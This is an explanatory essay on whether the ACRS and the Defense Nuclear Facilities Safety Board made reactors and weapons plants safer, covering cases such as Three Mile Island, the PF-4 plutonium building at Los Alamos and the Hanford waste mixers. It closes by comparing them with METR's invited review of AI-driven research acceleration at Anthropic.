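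On the same day in August 1966, the committee reported on Dresden 3 in Illinois. General Electric, the reactor's supplier, had strengthened its emergency cooling after pressure from the committee, according to Nuclear News. The ACRS's *Report on Dresden Nuclear Power Station* (1966) lists the resulting systems: high-pressure injection, a second system to flood the core rapidly once the reactor's pressure fell, two core sprays, and a connection to river water. The plant's owner promised equivalent changes at Dresden 2, which the committee had approved less than nine months earlier. Later that year Westinghouse introduced accumulators, tanks of pressurized water that empty into the reactor without a pump.

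The committee supported construction of both plants, on the understanding that it would see the final cooling designs before the companies made irreversible commitments. The AEC issued the Indian Point permit that October. Four years later, Consolidated Edison applied to start the reactor. In its *Report on Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2* (1970), the committee noted "major changes" to the emergency cooling. The plant now had four accumulators and spare pumps. The committee also agreed that the company could leave out the tank for catching molten fuel.

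This is good evidence that the committee had influence. It asked in writing for more cooling capacity, and the finished plant had a substantially different system. Its concern about the containment was addressed less fully, because the industry focused on preventing a meltdown and did much less about containing one.

The committee kept pushing for work on that second problem. The ACRS's *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program* (1966) called for prompt research on what happens when large masses of molten fuel meet water, including steam explosions and hydrogen production. The committee also wanted the industry to develop designs that could survive a broken pipe followed by a failure of the emergency cooling.

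At the committee's urging, the AEC set up a task force under William Ergen, a former committee member. In October 1967 Ergen's group reported that a meltdown was improbable and that emergency cooling designs were reliable. But it conceded that if the cooling failed after a pipe broke, the containment could fail too, so regulators could no longer assume that nothing would threaten the containment. The committee had also pressed the AEC to study emergency plans, and in 1970 the AEC added explicit requirements for these plans to its regulations.

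The NRC history also gives the committee some credit for the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large attempt to calculate the probability of a severe reactor accident, but the committee was one influence among several. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that experts had been looking for such probabilities since early in the Cold War. Likewise, the AEC's detailed rule on emergency cooling, adopted at the end of 1973, owed much to small-scale tests in Idaho in which the emergency water failed to reach a model core.

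### The warning before Three Mile Island

In the 1960s the committee and the AEC worried mostly about large pipe breaks. But the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 began with a small leak through a relief valve that stuck open.

Two people connected with the committee had already seen how operators could misread such a leak. Carlyle Michelson, a consultant to the committee, was an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. Jesse Ebersole, a committee member, had also worked there. In 1977 Michelson analyzed very small leaks in reactors designed by Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactors at Three Mile Island.

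Michelson's analysis concerned the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. Operators used the tank's water level to judge how much water was in the whole system. Michelson realized that during a small leak, steam could form elsewhere in the system and keep the tank's level high, so the tank might look full while the core was losing water.

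Late in 1977 Ebersole put questions about this to the NRC staff reviewing Pebble Springs, a plant proposed for Oregon. In January 1978 an NRC memo warned that a misleading level reading might cause operators to turn off the emergency pumps too early. But the memo went to reviewers of new designs, and nobody passed the warning on to the plants already running. TVA sent Michelson's analysis to Babcock & Wilcox that spring. The company took months to reply and did not alert its customers.

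Operators had already made the mistake once. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency water. The fuel survived because the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power and the operators found the leak in about 20 minutes. At Three Mile Island, the reactor was almost at full power and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, as they should have, but the operators throttled them because the pressurizer seemed to be full.

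The committee's record in this case is mixed. Its consultant understood the problem, and one of its members, Ebersole, took it to the NRC more than a year before the accident. But he raised it during the review of a plant that had not yet been built, and the NRC had no reliable way to turn an answer about one design into a warning to operators of other plants. The committee was part-time, with a small staff, and could not easily warn them itself. Something similar may have happened with instruments. In a July 1980 letter posted by the NRC, the committee said it had long been concerned that plants should have instruments able to follow a serious accident. It had raised the use of temperature sensors above the core in its reviews of several plants, including Davis-Besse.

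President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. In its report of October 1979, the Kemeny Commission recommended keeping the committee and strengthening it. Members would stay part time to protect their independence, but would have a larger staff to help them do their own analysis. They would no longer have to review every license application. The committee would also gain the right to raise any safety issue in licensing hearings and to demand a formal answer from the NRC.

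Congress kept the committee's duty to review every application. The right to a formal answer might have forced the NRC to take Ebersole's questions more seriously, but the answer would have gone to the committee. Even a good answer would have helped at Three Mile Island only if someone had also sent it to the control room.

The committee was more effective in the debate that followed the accident. In May 1979 it proposed that the NRC set numerical safety goals, and the next year it published a trial set. The NRC built on that set in its 1986 policy. One of the policy's goals is that an average person living near a reactor should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents.

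### The NuScale review

NuScale, an American company, designed a small reactor that cools itself without pumps, both in normal operation and in an accident. Like many reactors, it has boron dissolved in its cooling water to absorb neutrons and help limit the chain reaction.

In some accidents, water boils in the core and the steam carries heat away, but the boron stays behind. The steam condenses into almost pure water, which can collect in the downcomer, the space around the core through which water flows down before entering the core from below. If enough of this water reached the core at once, the chain reaction could restart after the reactor had shut down.

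The committee pressed this point in 2020, near the end of the NRC's review. Nuclear News reported that NuScale changed the design and the settings that trigger its safety systems. The committee then supported approval.

That account comes from an adviser on the committee's staff, and NuScale's engineers and the NRC staff also worked on the problem, so the committee cannot take all the credit. Still, the review came at a good time, before anyone had poured concrete. The problem also suited the committee's strengths, because spotting the hazard meant following water, steam and boron through the whole reactor over many hours. A specialist who checked only one chapter of the application could easily have missed it.

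### Counting accidents that did not happen

The number of accidents is very weak evidence of whether the committee's advice worked. Suppose a country has 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident in any year. The chance of having no severe accident in 50 years is about 61 percent. If an advisory committee cut the risk in half, this would rise to about 78 percent, so 50 years without a severe accident would be unsurprising either way.

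Letters and designs are better evidence because they can show that the committee raised a problem and that the company then changed something. Even so, the company might have made the change on its own, and the old design might never have failed. Most of the histories also come from the NRC or the committee's own staff, who naturally remember the successes. Three Mile Island is a useful check because people with no stake in the committee's reputation investigated it.

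The letters also show that the committee rarely held up a plant. It usually listed the open problems, said the company could resolve them during construction, and supported the permit. This worked at Indian Point, where the committee saw the changes four years later. It worked less well for the risk that a reactor's control rods would fail to shut it down when needed. A committee consultant raised this risk in January 1969, but in 1970 the committee let Indian Point 2 start up with the question unsettled, and the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1984.

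The committee probably did make reactors safer, mainly through better emergency cooling in the 1960s. This conclusion depends on engineering judgment. More cooling water, delivered by several independent systems, makes a meltdown less likely after a pipe breaks, even if nobody can identify a specific accident it prevented.

### Duplication, delay and cost

Critics of the committee mostly accept that it was valuable in the 1960s, when every reactor was new and the AEC's staff had little experience. They object that the NRC now has a large expert staff whose work the committee repeats.

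The fullest version of this argument comes from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors. For *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, Emche, Greenwald and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 35 people, including current and former committee members, NRC commissioners and staff. They counted about 10 full committee meetings and 50 subcommittee meetings each year.

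A subcommittee is supposed to have three to six members with the relevant expertise. Emche and colleagues checked seven subcommittee meetings held from August to October 2022 and found that seven to nine members attended each one. Eight members attended the full committee's meeting that October. NRC staff and companies were therefore often presenting the same material twice to much the same people.

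The committee cost about $5 million to $5.5 million a year, which nuclear companies paid through their annual fees to the NRC. Applicants also paid directly for the hours that NRC staff spent preparing for committee meetings. Some interviewees thought the staff prepared far too much, with several rehearsals for one meeting, partly because some members questioned them as if they were defending a dissertation. Because the committee usually became involved at the end of a review, a missed meeting could delay it by several months.

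The NRC staff caused some of the delay. They had agreed to deliver documents four weeks before each meeting but were often late. Emche and colleagues gave no total for the staff's preparation time or for the delay to a typical application, which probably cost more than the committee's budget. That budget is small compared with the harm the committee is meant to prevent. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, enough to run the committee at its 2023 cost for almost two centuries.

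The interviewees overwhelmingly thought the committee could be valuable, above all on new technology, and did not want to abolish it. Several praised its help with smaller emergency planning zones for advanced reactors. Emche and colleagues recommended that Congress end the mandatory review of every application, as the Kemeny Commission had recommended in 1979, and limit the committee to novel issues that matter for safety. Their further claim that regulators in comparable countries manage without an equivalent body is overstated, since France's nuclear regulator, for example, consults a standing group of outside experts on reactors.

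Some of the most telling criticism has come from people who later joined the committee or the commission. At a public meeting on June 5, 2026, Gregory Halnon, the committee's current chairman, who used to work in the industry, recalled a license renewal in which a subcommittee chairman asked for something to put in the report to make it look as though the committee had done its job (NRC, *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2026). Commissioner Douglas Weaver, who has worked for both the NRC and the industry, said at the same meeting that people on both sides had seen the committee as "running the gauntlet."

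### Executive Order 14300

In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 cut the committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum as part of an overhaul to speed up the NRC's licensing.

The committee had already been trying to cut back, and Halnon called the order a "burning platform" that made it move faster. Members now use a flow chart to decide what to review. They first ask whether the law requires a review, then look for the novel features that the order told them to focus on. One specialist reads each document and recommends whether the committee should take it up, whereas everyone used to read it first. The committee has also cut its subcommittees from nine or ten to three.

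The committee's reviews of new reactors have changed even more. Members used to work through an application chapter by chapter after the NRC staff had finished reviewing it. They now start as soon as the NRC accepts the application, and concentrate on the safety case, the overall argument that the plant can control its heat and contain its radioactive material. They look closely at new features and mostly accept the technical details of familiar ones. A plant planned at Clinch River in Tennessee uses well-understood technology, and its review took only one or two meetings.

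The commissioners were pleased. Chairman Ho Nieh spoke of "a new ACRS," and Weaver said the changes were right. Commissioner Matthew Marzano thought the committee's independent reviews were more important than ever, with so many untested designs on the way, but he didn't want it to become a bottleneck. The praise is weak evidence that the reforms are safe, because neither the commissioners nor the committee's members had much to gain from attacking the order. The commissioners appoint the members, and Trump had dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, the previous June.

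The members did raise some serious concerns, but directed them at applicants and NRC staff, not the order. Dave Petti, the vice chairman, described a company that wanted to depart from accepted design standards for its type of reactor, although nobody had operated one like it. The committee objected, but the NRC staff disagreed. The company had also declared all its design criteria trade secrets, so members could not discuss them in an open meeting. Halnon suspected that some companies were designing a reactor first and then adjusting the safety criteria to fit it. Nieh replied that this might sometimes be appropriate.

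Petti also feared that the review schedule would make staff feel "under great pressure" to accept applications that were not ready. The NRC has committed itself to finishing reviews within 18 months of accepting an application.

Commissioner David Wright asked whether looking for novel features conflicted with judging the whole plant. Craig Harrington, another member, admitted there could be some tension. He said a familiar part might need another review if a company used it in a new way, so the committee would not treat an earlier review as permanent. Petti added that members still check each of the plant's basic safety functions from the top down, which gives them a second chance to catch something they had screened out using the flow chart.

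The earlier cases suggest that the new approach is strongest on unusual designs and weakest on familiar equipment. The boron problem at NuScale came from an unusual cooling system, which would almost certainly meet the test for novelty. The much larger reactors of 1966 probably would too. The misleading water level at Three Mile Island involved a standard tank and an ordinary valve in a common type of reactor, so a committee looking for novelty could easily miss it. Petti's top-down check might catch such a problem, but only if someone thought to ask what the operators would see.

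Another drawback is that the committee does less of its work in public. Halnon said that members now often settle a question with a one-hour phone call to the NRC staff instead of holding a subcommittee meeting. They also compare notes with the staff in a short private session before a review begins. By his account, much of the committee's value never appears in its letters, because companies and staff fix problems during these exchanges. This is efficient, but outsiders cannot learn from a concern that leaves no record, which was also the problem with the Fermi letter.

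Defenders reply that the committee does not duplicate the NRC staff's work. The staff check each part of an application against the rules, while the committee considers whether the whole plant makes sense. In *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, Stein describes the commissioners, the staff and the committee as three separate checks, and argues that all of them need protection from political pressure. Such pressure was already a concern in 2011, when four commissioners complained to the White House that the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, had intimidated both the staff and the committee.

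The argument about different jobs is convincing for a new design but much less so for the tenth copy of an old one. The critics, the Kemeny Commission and the current committee largely agree on this. They differ more over who should decide whether a reactor is familiar enough for the committee to skip reviewing it. The members now decide this themselves, using the flow chart. That is safer than leaving the decision to the applicant or to commissioners with a deadline.

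The committee has no figures yet to show whether it misses more problems in its shorter reviews. Halnon told the commissioners that performance indicators would mean little this early, and he planned to have observers compare the committee's meetings with its own guidance in the last quarter of 2026. For most of the new reactors it has reviewed so far, companies have applied only for construction permits, often with less analysis than companies supplied for the existing plants. Petti expects that the first applications to operate these reactors will need more intensive reviews. Because different people may be on the committee by then, he wants each company's construction documents to list the research the company still has to do.

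## Did the defense board make weapons plants safer?

The best-documented test of the defense board's influence is PF-4, the plutonium building at Los Alamos. Workers there melt, dissolve and shape plutonium, and no other defense plant can currently make pits. In December 2008 DOE's local office approved the first major update of the building's safety basis in 12 years. The laboratory's analysts had identified 20 possible accidents that, without safety controls, could give the public a dose near or above DOE's guideline. Controls brought the dose below the guideline for 19 of them. The exception was an earthquake that would start a fire across the main floor, with a calculated dose of 2,900 rem to a person at the edge of the site.

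DOE uses a guideline of 25 rem to decide when a building needs "safety-class" controls, the most reliable kind. John Till, who runs a company that estimates radiation doses, told the Santa Fe Reporter (2011) that 25 rem was "a fairly high number" but fairly unlikely to damage a person's health. A dose of 2,900 rem from plutonium would not kill quickly, unlike a large dose from tritium. Inhaled plutonium stays in the lungs, bones and liver for decades, and the main danger is cancer.

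In the accident, shaking knocks over gloveboxes and spills plutonium. A furnace or damaged wiring starts a fire, which lifts fine particles into the air. Hot air then pushes the particles out of the building, and people downwind breathe them in. Analysts estimate how much escapes by multiplying five numbers:

escaped plutonium = material at risk × damage ratio × airborne release fraction × respirable fraction × leak path factor

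The material at risk is the plutonium present, and the damage ratio is the share of it that the accident affects. The next two numbers are the share of the affected plutonium that becomes airborne and the share of the airborne particles small enough to breathe in. The leak path factor is the share that gets out of the building, which was 40 percent in the 2008 analysis. Analysts then convert the result to a dose using assumptions about the weather and people's breathing. Because the numbers are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the dose, whether the change comes from a safer building or a more optimistic assumption.

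### What the board asked for

DOE's local office let the building keep operating because it expected an earthquake that large less than once in a thousand years and was counting on planned improvements, such as stronger stands for the gloveboxes most likely to start a fire. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board disagreed in its *Recommendation 2009-2 to the Secretary of Energy* (2009) because the improvements were years away and would leave some fire risks in place. A furnace could still break loose inside a glovebox that stayed upright, and fires could start in places the improvements did not cover.

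The board asked for immediate steps to reduce the possible dose, followed by a sound long-term plan. For that plan, it favored "active" ventilation, in which fans draw air through filters before it leaves the building. The fans would have to keep running after an earthquake. The NNSA had turned down some ventilation improvements that June because its safety strategy did not require them.

Energy Secretary Steven Chu accepted the recommendation in February 2010. He replied that the laboratory had recently removed nearly 11 tons of combustible material, installed 195 heat-resistant air filters, and moved plutonium from 60 suspect containers into stronger ones.

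It is hard to say how much of this the board caused. *Defense Board Catches Los Alamos Trying to Dodge Plutonium Safety Vulnerability*, a post by the watchdog group POGO, claimed that DOE did nothing until the board was about to make the problem public. DOE dated some of the work to fiscal 2009, which ended almost a month before the recommendation. But the board had written to the NNSA about weaknesses in the building's safety analysis as early as May 2008, so its influence may have begun before the recommendation.

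### How 2,900 rem became 23

The first big drop in the estimate came mostly from better calculations. The 2008 analysis had assumed that about 5 metric tons of plutonium were molten, nearly a hundred times as much as the building could melt at once. The laboratory's December 2009 analysis divided the plutonium into six forms, in realistic amounts, and the estimated dose fell to 189 rem. It also came with stricter limits on how much of each form the building could hold.

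Three forms made up 11 percent of the plutonium but produced 85 percent of the dose: molten metal, burning or boiling solutions, and finely ground heat-source plutonium, which is used in long-lasting power supplies. The Department of Energy acknowledged in its *Implementation Plan for Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2009-2* (2010) that stopping work with these forms would bring the dose close to 25 rem. It decided against stopping because the weapons program needed the work and a severe earthquake was unlikely.

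The estimate then jumped when new information about earthquakes showed that the building could partly collapse. The NNSA calculated a dose of 2,100 rem in an accident it expected once in 5,000 years. It restricted work in the weakest areas and strengthened the roof, which lowered the calculated dose to 143 rem by October 2011. That month its local office also approved a new analysis of the earthquake fire, with a dose of 23 rem, just below the guideline.

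The board's engineers checked this analysis and concluded that the dose was more than 100 rem. The board explained the difference in a June 2012 letter. In the laboratory's computer model, 18 percent of the airborne plutonium escaped in an accident that combined spills and fires. The analysts used 18 percent for the fires but only 5 percent for the spills. Using 18 percent for both would raise the total dose by about 80 percent.

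They had also assumed that 30 percent of the finest heat-source powder would be breathable after a spill, and 10 percent after a fire, although its grains were already small enough to breathe. They had assumed 100 percent for a dropped container of the same powder. Using 100 percent throughout would multiply the total dose by 3.3. Together, the two corrections give a dose of about 137 rem (23 × 1.8 × 3.3).

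The board's engineers found other weak assumptions. The model relied on plasterboard walls staying up in an earthquake, although nobody had shown that they would. At least two supporting studies had also not received the independent review that the laboratory's rules required. The NNSA had approved the analysis and was about to start using it, so these findings are strong evidence that the board was useful.

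| Date | Calculated dose at the site's edge | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | 2,900 rem | Fire across the main floor, with far too much molten plutonium |
| December 2009 | 189 rem | The same fire, with realistic amounts |
| June 2011 | 2,100 rem | Partial collapse and fire |
| October 2011 | 143 rem | Earthquake and fire after the first structural repairs |
| October 2011 | 23 rem | The laboratory's new analysis of the earthquake fire |
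| June 2012 | More than 100 rem | The board's correction of the 23 rem estimate |
| April 2024 | About 7 rem | A draft analysis that relies on sprinklers and the building's structure |

In January 2013 the DNFSB told Chu that a study by the laboratory's contractor had found the building still vulnerable to collapse. A collapse would defeat most of the safety measures taken since 2009. Chu replied in the Department of Energy's *Assessment of PF-4 Seismic Accident Risk and Risk Reduction Measures* (2013) that a collapse could make the public dose 40 times greater, but would take an earthquake expected about once in 10,000 years. He kept the building open, lowered the limits on how much plutonium it could hold, and promised two structural changes within three years. The department expected its short-term measures to cut the dose by 30 to 60 percent.

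### The ventilation DOE did not build

In its 2010 plan, DOE called an earthquake-proof upgrade of the whole ventilation system "prohibitively expensive" and proposed to strengthen only one part, which might be enough to keep air flowing into the building instead of out. Seven years later, DOE had not finished this work.

The board closed the recommendation in January 2017 anyway. It told DOE that the 2010 plan no longer matched conditions in the building and that "significant questions" remained about the building's long-term use. Managers at Los Alamos credited the closure to their work on the building, in a memo that appeared in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *LANL Internal Memo Addresses Ongoing Safety Improvements At TA-55 Plutonium Facility*. They had made real improvements, but the board did not say in its letter that the problem was solved. Eight months earlier, it had warned that the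 fire sprinklers could not be relied on after an earthquake, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 20 No. 21*.

Board members also disagreed about what DOE had promised. A draft of the closing letter said the plan included safety-class ventilation. Sean Sullivan, then a member of the board and later its chairman, objected in *Recommendation 2009-2 Status* (2016) that DOE had promised only to assess its options, and that Chu had made any upgrade depend on its costs and benefits. The plan's wording mostly supports him. In it, DOE promised designs, a schedule and a source of money, and was allowed to finish by showing on paper that the dose was well below 25 rem.

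In March 2022 the NNSA told the board that it would not upgrade the ventilation to safety class after all. It would instead rely on "passive" confinement, meaning the building itself would hold most of the plutonium in. The laboratory's 2024 draft analysis added the sprinklers as a safety-class control because they would cool a fire and reduce the hot air that pushes particles outside. These and other controls cut the calculated dose from 257 rem to about 7.

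The board's staff were skeptical. In a report the board sent to Energy Secretary Chris Wright in October 2025, they wrote that nobody in the nuclear industry had calculated a dose reduction from sprinklers this way before. The laboratory fed the results of one computer model into another without working out how the errors might build up. When it tested one of the models on air flowing past a simple cube, the model's results did not fully match the experiments.

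The draft assumes that between 1.6 and 6.7 percent of the airborne plutonium would escape from the main floor. At Lawrence Livermore, a California laboratory whose plutonium building has active ventilation, the assumed figure is 0.0002 percent for air that passes through the final filters. Filters are also much easier to test than a prediction about smoke, doors and wind.

Still, the staff judged the overall set of controls adequate, and the building is stronger than it was in 2009. Its outer structure can now withstand an earthquake expected once in 2,500 years. The laboratory has put stronger stands under every glovebox that may hold molten plutonium, and has upgraded and tested the sprinklers. After discussions with the board's staff, it began installing emergency lights that would survive an earthquake. The lights matter to the public as well as to workers, because a slower evacuation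 may keep the doors open longer.

Other work has fallen behind, partly for lack of money. The sprinklers share a water supply with ordinary buildings, whose pipes could break in an earthquake. Until the laboratory separates the water supplies, workers would have to go outside after an earthquake and close a series of valves by hand. The NNSA also plans to repackage large amounts of heat-source plutonium in the building. In September 2025 the DNFSB warned that an accident during this work could give the public a significant radiation dose that existing controls could not reduce.

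Small fires have continued too. The 2010 plan promised a preliminary design for protecting gloveboxes, either with fire suppression or by filling them with inert gas. Sixteen years later, Horwath (2026) reported in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* that most gloveboxes still lacked automatic suppression. None of the four preventable fires since 2023 came close to the floor-wide fire in the 2008 analysis. But the laboratory relies on limiting combustible material and ignition sources to keep a fire small after an earthquake, and these fires suggest that such precautions often fail even during ordinary work.

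### Mixing waste at Hanford

Hanford's underground tanks hold about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste from making plutonium. DOE hired the engineering company Bechtel to build a plant that would turn the waste into glass. In the original design, the waste would first pass through large vessels in the Pretreatment Facility. Some of the vessels would sit in sealed rooms that nobody could enter once the plant was running, so the engineers avoided mixers with moving parts.

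They chose pulse jet mixers, which are tubes inside the vessel that draw in liquid and force it back out with compressed air. If the jets are too weak, heavy particles settle on the bottom, where enough plutonium could collect to start a chain reaction. The waste also gives off hydrogen, which could build up in the settled layer and later burn or explode. Poor mixing would also make it hard to take a representative sample of the vessel's contents.

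The board raised these dangers in December 2010 in Recommendation 2010-2, published in the Federal Register as *Pulse Jet Mixing at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant*. The board wanted DOE to test the mixers at large scale, because results from small vessels might not apply to big ones. This was sound advice because the plant's vessels would be almost impossible to repair. DOE took until November 2011 to agree on a plan with the board's staff.

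In 2012 DOE stopped most construction on the Pretreatment Facility to deal with mixing and other technical problems. It later tested a full-size vessel with six mixers. According to Hanford Vit Plant, the project's own website, a DOE manager expected the final tests to lead to construction starting again. The board had closed its recommendation in January 2014, long before those tests. Exchange Monitor's *DOE Reports Advances Fixing Waste Treatment Plant Technical Issues* later reported that DOE appeared to have resolved the risk of a chain reaction and two risks from burning gas, but still had to show that the mixers could handle the most radioactive waste.

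DOE has since found a way to start making glass without the Pretreatment Facility, beginning with the less radioactive part of the waste. According to DOE, Washington State authorized it in late fiscal 2025 to process the first 3 million gallons. The dispute over mixing so ended without a working version of the original design.

The board deserves only part of the credit for exposing the problem. Outside experts had told the project in 2006 that the mixing was inadequate, and some of the project's own engineers agreed. But those engineers had a schedule to meet, and the board's formal recommendation forced the Secretary of Energy to address their concern in public.

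### The dispute over safety culture

One of those engineers was Walter Tamosaitis, who worked for URS, Bechtel's main subcontractor. He lost his position on the project in July 2010 after raising technical concerns, including some about mixing, and wrote to the board. Its investigators interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents. In June 2011 the board concluded in Recommendation 2011-1 that managers at both DOE and the contractor had discouraged people from raising safety problems.

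Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman accepted the recommendation but disputed the finding behind it. DOE's safety office had examined the project in 2010 and reported that most of the people it interviewed felt free to raise concerns. DOE's objection was reasonable because 45 witnesses can show that managers treated some people badly, but not how common this was among the project's thousands of workers.

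DOE's safety office then did a second review, with outside specialists and a wider staff survey. In January 2012 it reported that a significant number of DOE and contractor employees were reluctant to raise safety or quality concerns, and that people in some Bechtel groups feared retaliation. DOE's own evidence therefore supported the board on the main point. A follow-up in 2014 still found employees unwilling to speak up. In 2015 URS's new owner paid Tamosaitis $4.1 million to settle his lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing.

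The board had warned about a related weakness in 2004, when DOE planned to give its field offices and contractors more responsibility for safety. Its Recommendation 2004-1 drew on two recent failures elsewhere. The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003 after NASA managers had grown used to foam hitting the shuttle during launches. At the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, the operator put off inspections while acid ate a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. In both cases, managers explained away warning signs under pressure to keep to a schedule.

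The board argued that DOE needed senior safety experts at headquarters who did not answer to the managers responsible for production. DOE agreed and appointed officials called central technical authorities, and its 2026 account of its safety system still includes them. But these officials did not stop the NNSA from approving the 23 rem analysis at Los Alamos or prevent the trouble at Hanford, so even a useful internal reviewer may need an outsider to check its work.

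### Which advice DOE followed

At Los Alamos, DOE quickly made the cheaper fixes, such as removing combustible material and repackaging plutonium. It also paid for major structural repairs once its own studies showed that the building could collapse. But it considered the expensive ventilation upgrade for 12 years and then dropped it. The board could demand reports throughout but had no power to make DOE spend the money.

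The board had an advantage in this case because DOE itself had set the 25 rem guideline, so nobody had to persuade the department that 2,900 rem was too much. But DOE could meet a numerical guideline by either improving the building or revising the calculation, and revising the calculation was usually cheaper. Some revisions were right, such as the one correcting an impossible amount of molten plutonium, but others contained errors that it took the board's engineers to notice.

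Advice alone therefore seems to have made these plants safer, though slowly and incompletely. Publicity helped, but the board also needed engineers who could redo DOE's calculations and the documents to do so. DOE's recent refusals to share documents threaten this checking most directly.

### Cost and remote risks

Critics complain that the board pushes DOE to spend heavily to guard against accidents that will almost certainly never happen. The NNSA's figures for the 2011 collapse give this complaint some support. The agency estimated that the roughly 20,000 people living within 10 miles would receive an average dose of 4 rem. At its rate of 0.0006 cancer deaths per rem, that comes to 48 deaths over the following decades (20,000 × 4 × 0.0006).

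If the accident happens once in 5,000 years, this averages about one death per century. US agencies often value preventing a death at a little over $10 million, so eliminating the risk would be worth about $100,000 a year by this measure. The NNSA also pointed out that an earthquake strong enough to wreck the building would itself kill people in the surrounding towns, probably more than the plutonium would.

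But these figures don't count the workers inside the building, the cost of cleaning up a contaminated town, or the loss of the only plant that can make pits. They also don't show how unevenly the harm would fall. The NNSA estimated that a person at the edge of the site would receive 350 rem even in typical weather. At its rate for higher doses, 0.0012 deaths per rem, this would add about 42 percentage points to that person's chance of dying from cancer.

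The estimates were also unstable. In 2009 the laboratory calculated a dose of 189 rem, and two years later new information about earthquakes raised the figure to 2,100 rem. When an estimate can change that much, a very low calculated risk is a weak reason to stop looking for problems. The critics have a better argument about particular remedies. DOE was entitled to ask whether the ventilation upgrade was worth its cost, and the board's case would have been stronger if it had done its own cost comparison.

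### Proposals to close or shrink the board

Sullivan became the board's chairman in January 2017. That June he wrote privately to the White House budget office, proposing that the government abolish the board. In the letter, which the Center for Public Integrity made public in October, he called the board a relic of the Cold War and argued that DOE could now oversee its own safety.

DOE has far more safety staff and written rules than it did in 1988. But its reviewers had approved the 23 rem analysis five years before Sullivan wrote, and in its first review of Hanford, DOE had missed much of what it found in the second. The proposal did not advance in Congress, and Sullivan left the board in early 2018.

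His successor, Bruce Hamilton, announced a smaller change that August, a plan to cut the agency's staff by about a third while stationing more inspectors at the plants. More inspectors would have helped the board notice everyday failures, such as a disabled sprinkler. But specialists at headquarters had found the errors in the Los Alamos analysis because they had time to work through it line by line, and the plan would have left fewer of them. Congress blocked the plan in the spending law for fiscal 2019.

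Outside reviewers had found faults in how the board ran itself. In 2015 GAO criticized it for leaving some procedures unwritten and not routinely publishing members' votes. The two 2018 reviews that blamed feuding members for the agency's poor performance were more damaging.

Those divisions may have affected the board's advice as well as its morale. In his 2016 objection to the letter on Los Alamos, Sullivan wrote that since the summer of 2013 the board had "pointedly avoided" saying whether the plutonium building needed more safety improvements. It was waiting for a new earthquake study, which the NNSA had promised in 2012 and still had not finished when the board closed the recommendation. The board had reason to want better evidence, but while it waited, DOE did not have to accept or reject any new advice about the building.

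## What comparable oversight do AI developers have now?

The defense board found mistakes at Los Alamos because the law entitled its engineers to see DOE's calculations. Outsiders usually need an invitation from an American AI company to check its calculations. The most thorough check of this kind took place at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, between August 12 and October 29, 2026. The reviewers came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be.

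METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because people may have less time to test each new model if earlier models help build it.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known news site. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's own list of the data it studied, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes measurements from the main stages of training and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

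METR called this access unprecedented. But Anthropic had chosen to invite METR and could turn down individual requests. Unlike the defense board, METR had no legal right to insist. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and results that a computer can grade. METR's team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and its members did not all agree.

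The main public evidence on whether the pace of progress has doubled is an index that combines scores from many tests. The scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. From this evidence alone, a reader could reasonably doubt that the pace had doubled. METR was more confident, partly because it had seen data that isn't public.

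METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On that estimate, if the company's rate went from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the idea may turn out to be useless.

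### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report that was not already public. METR could say when the company had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a company gets from the same computing power) and details of what might slow the research down.

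Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would increase the danger. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

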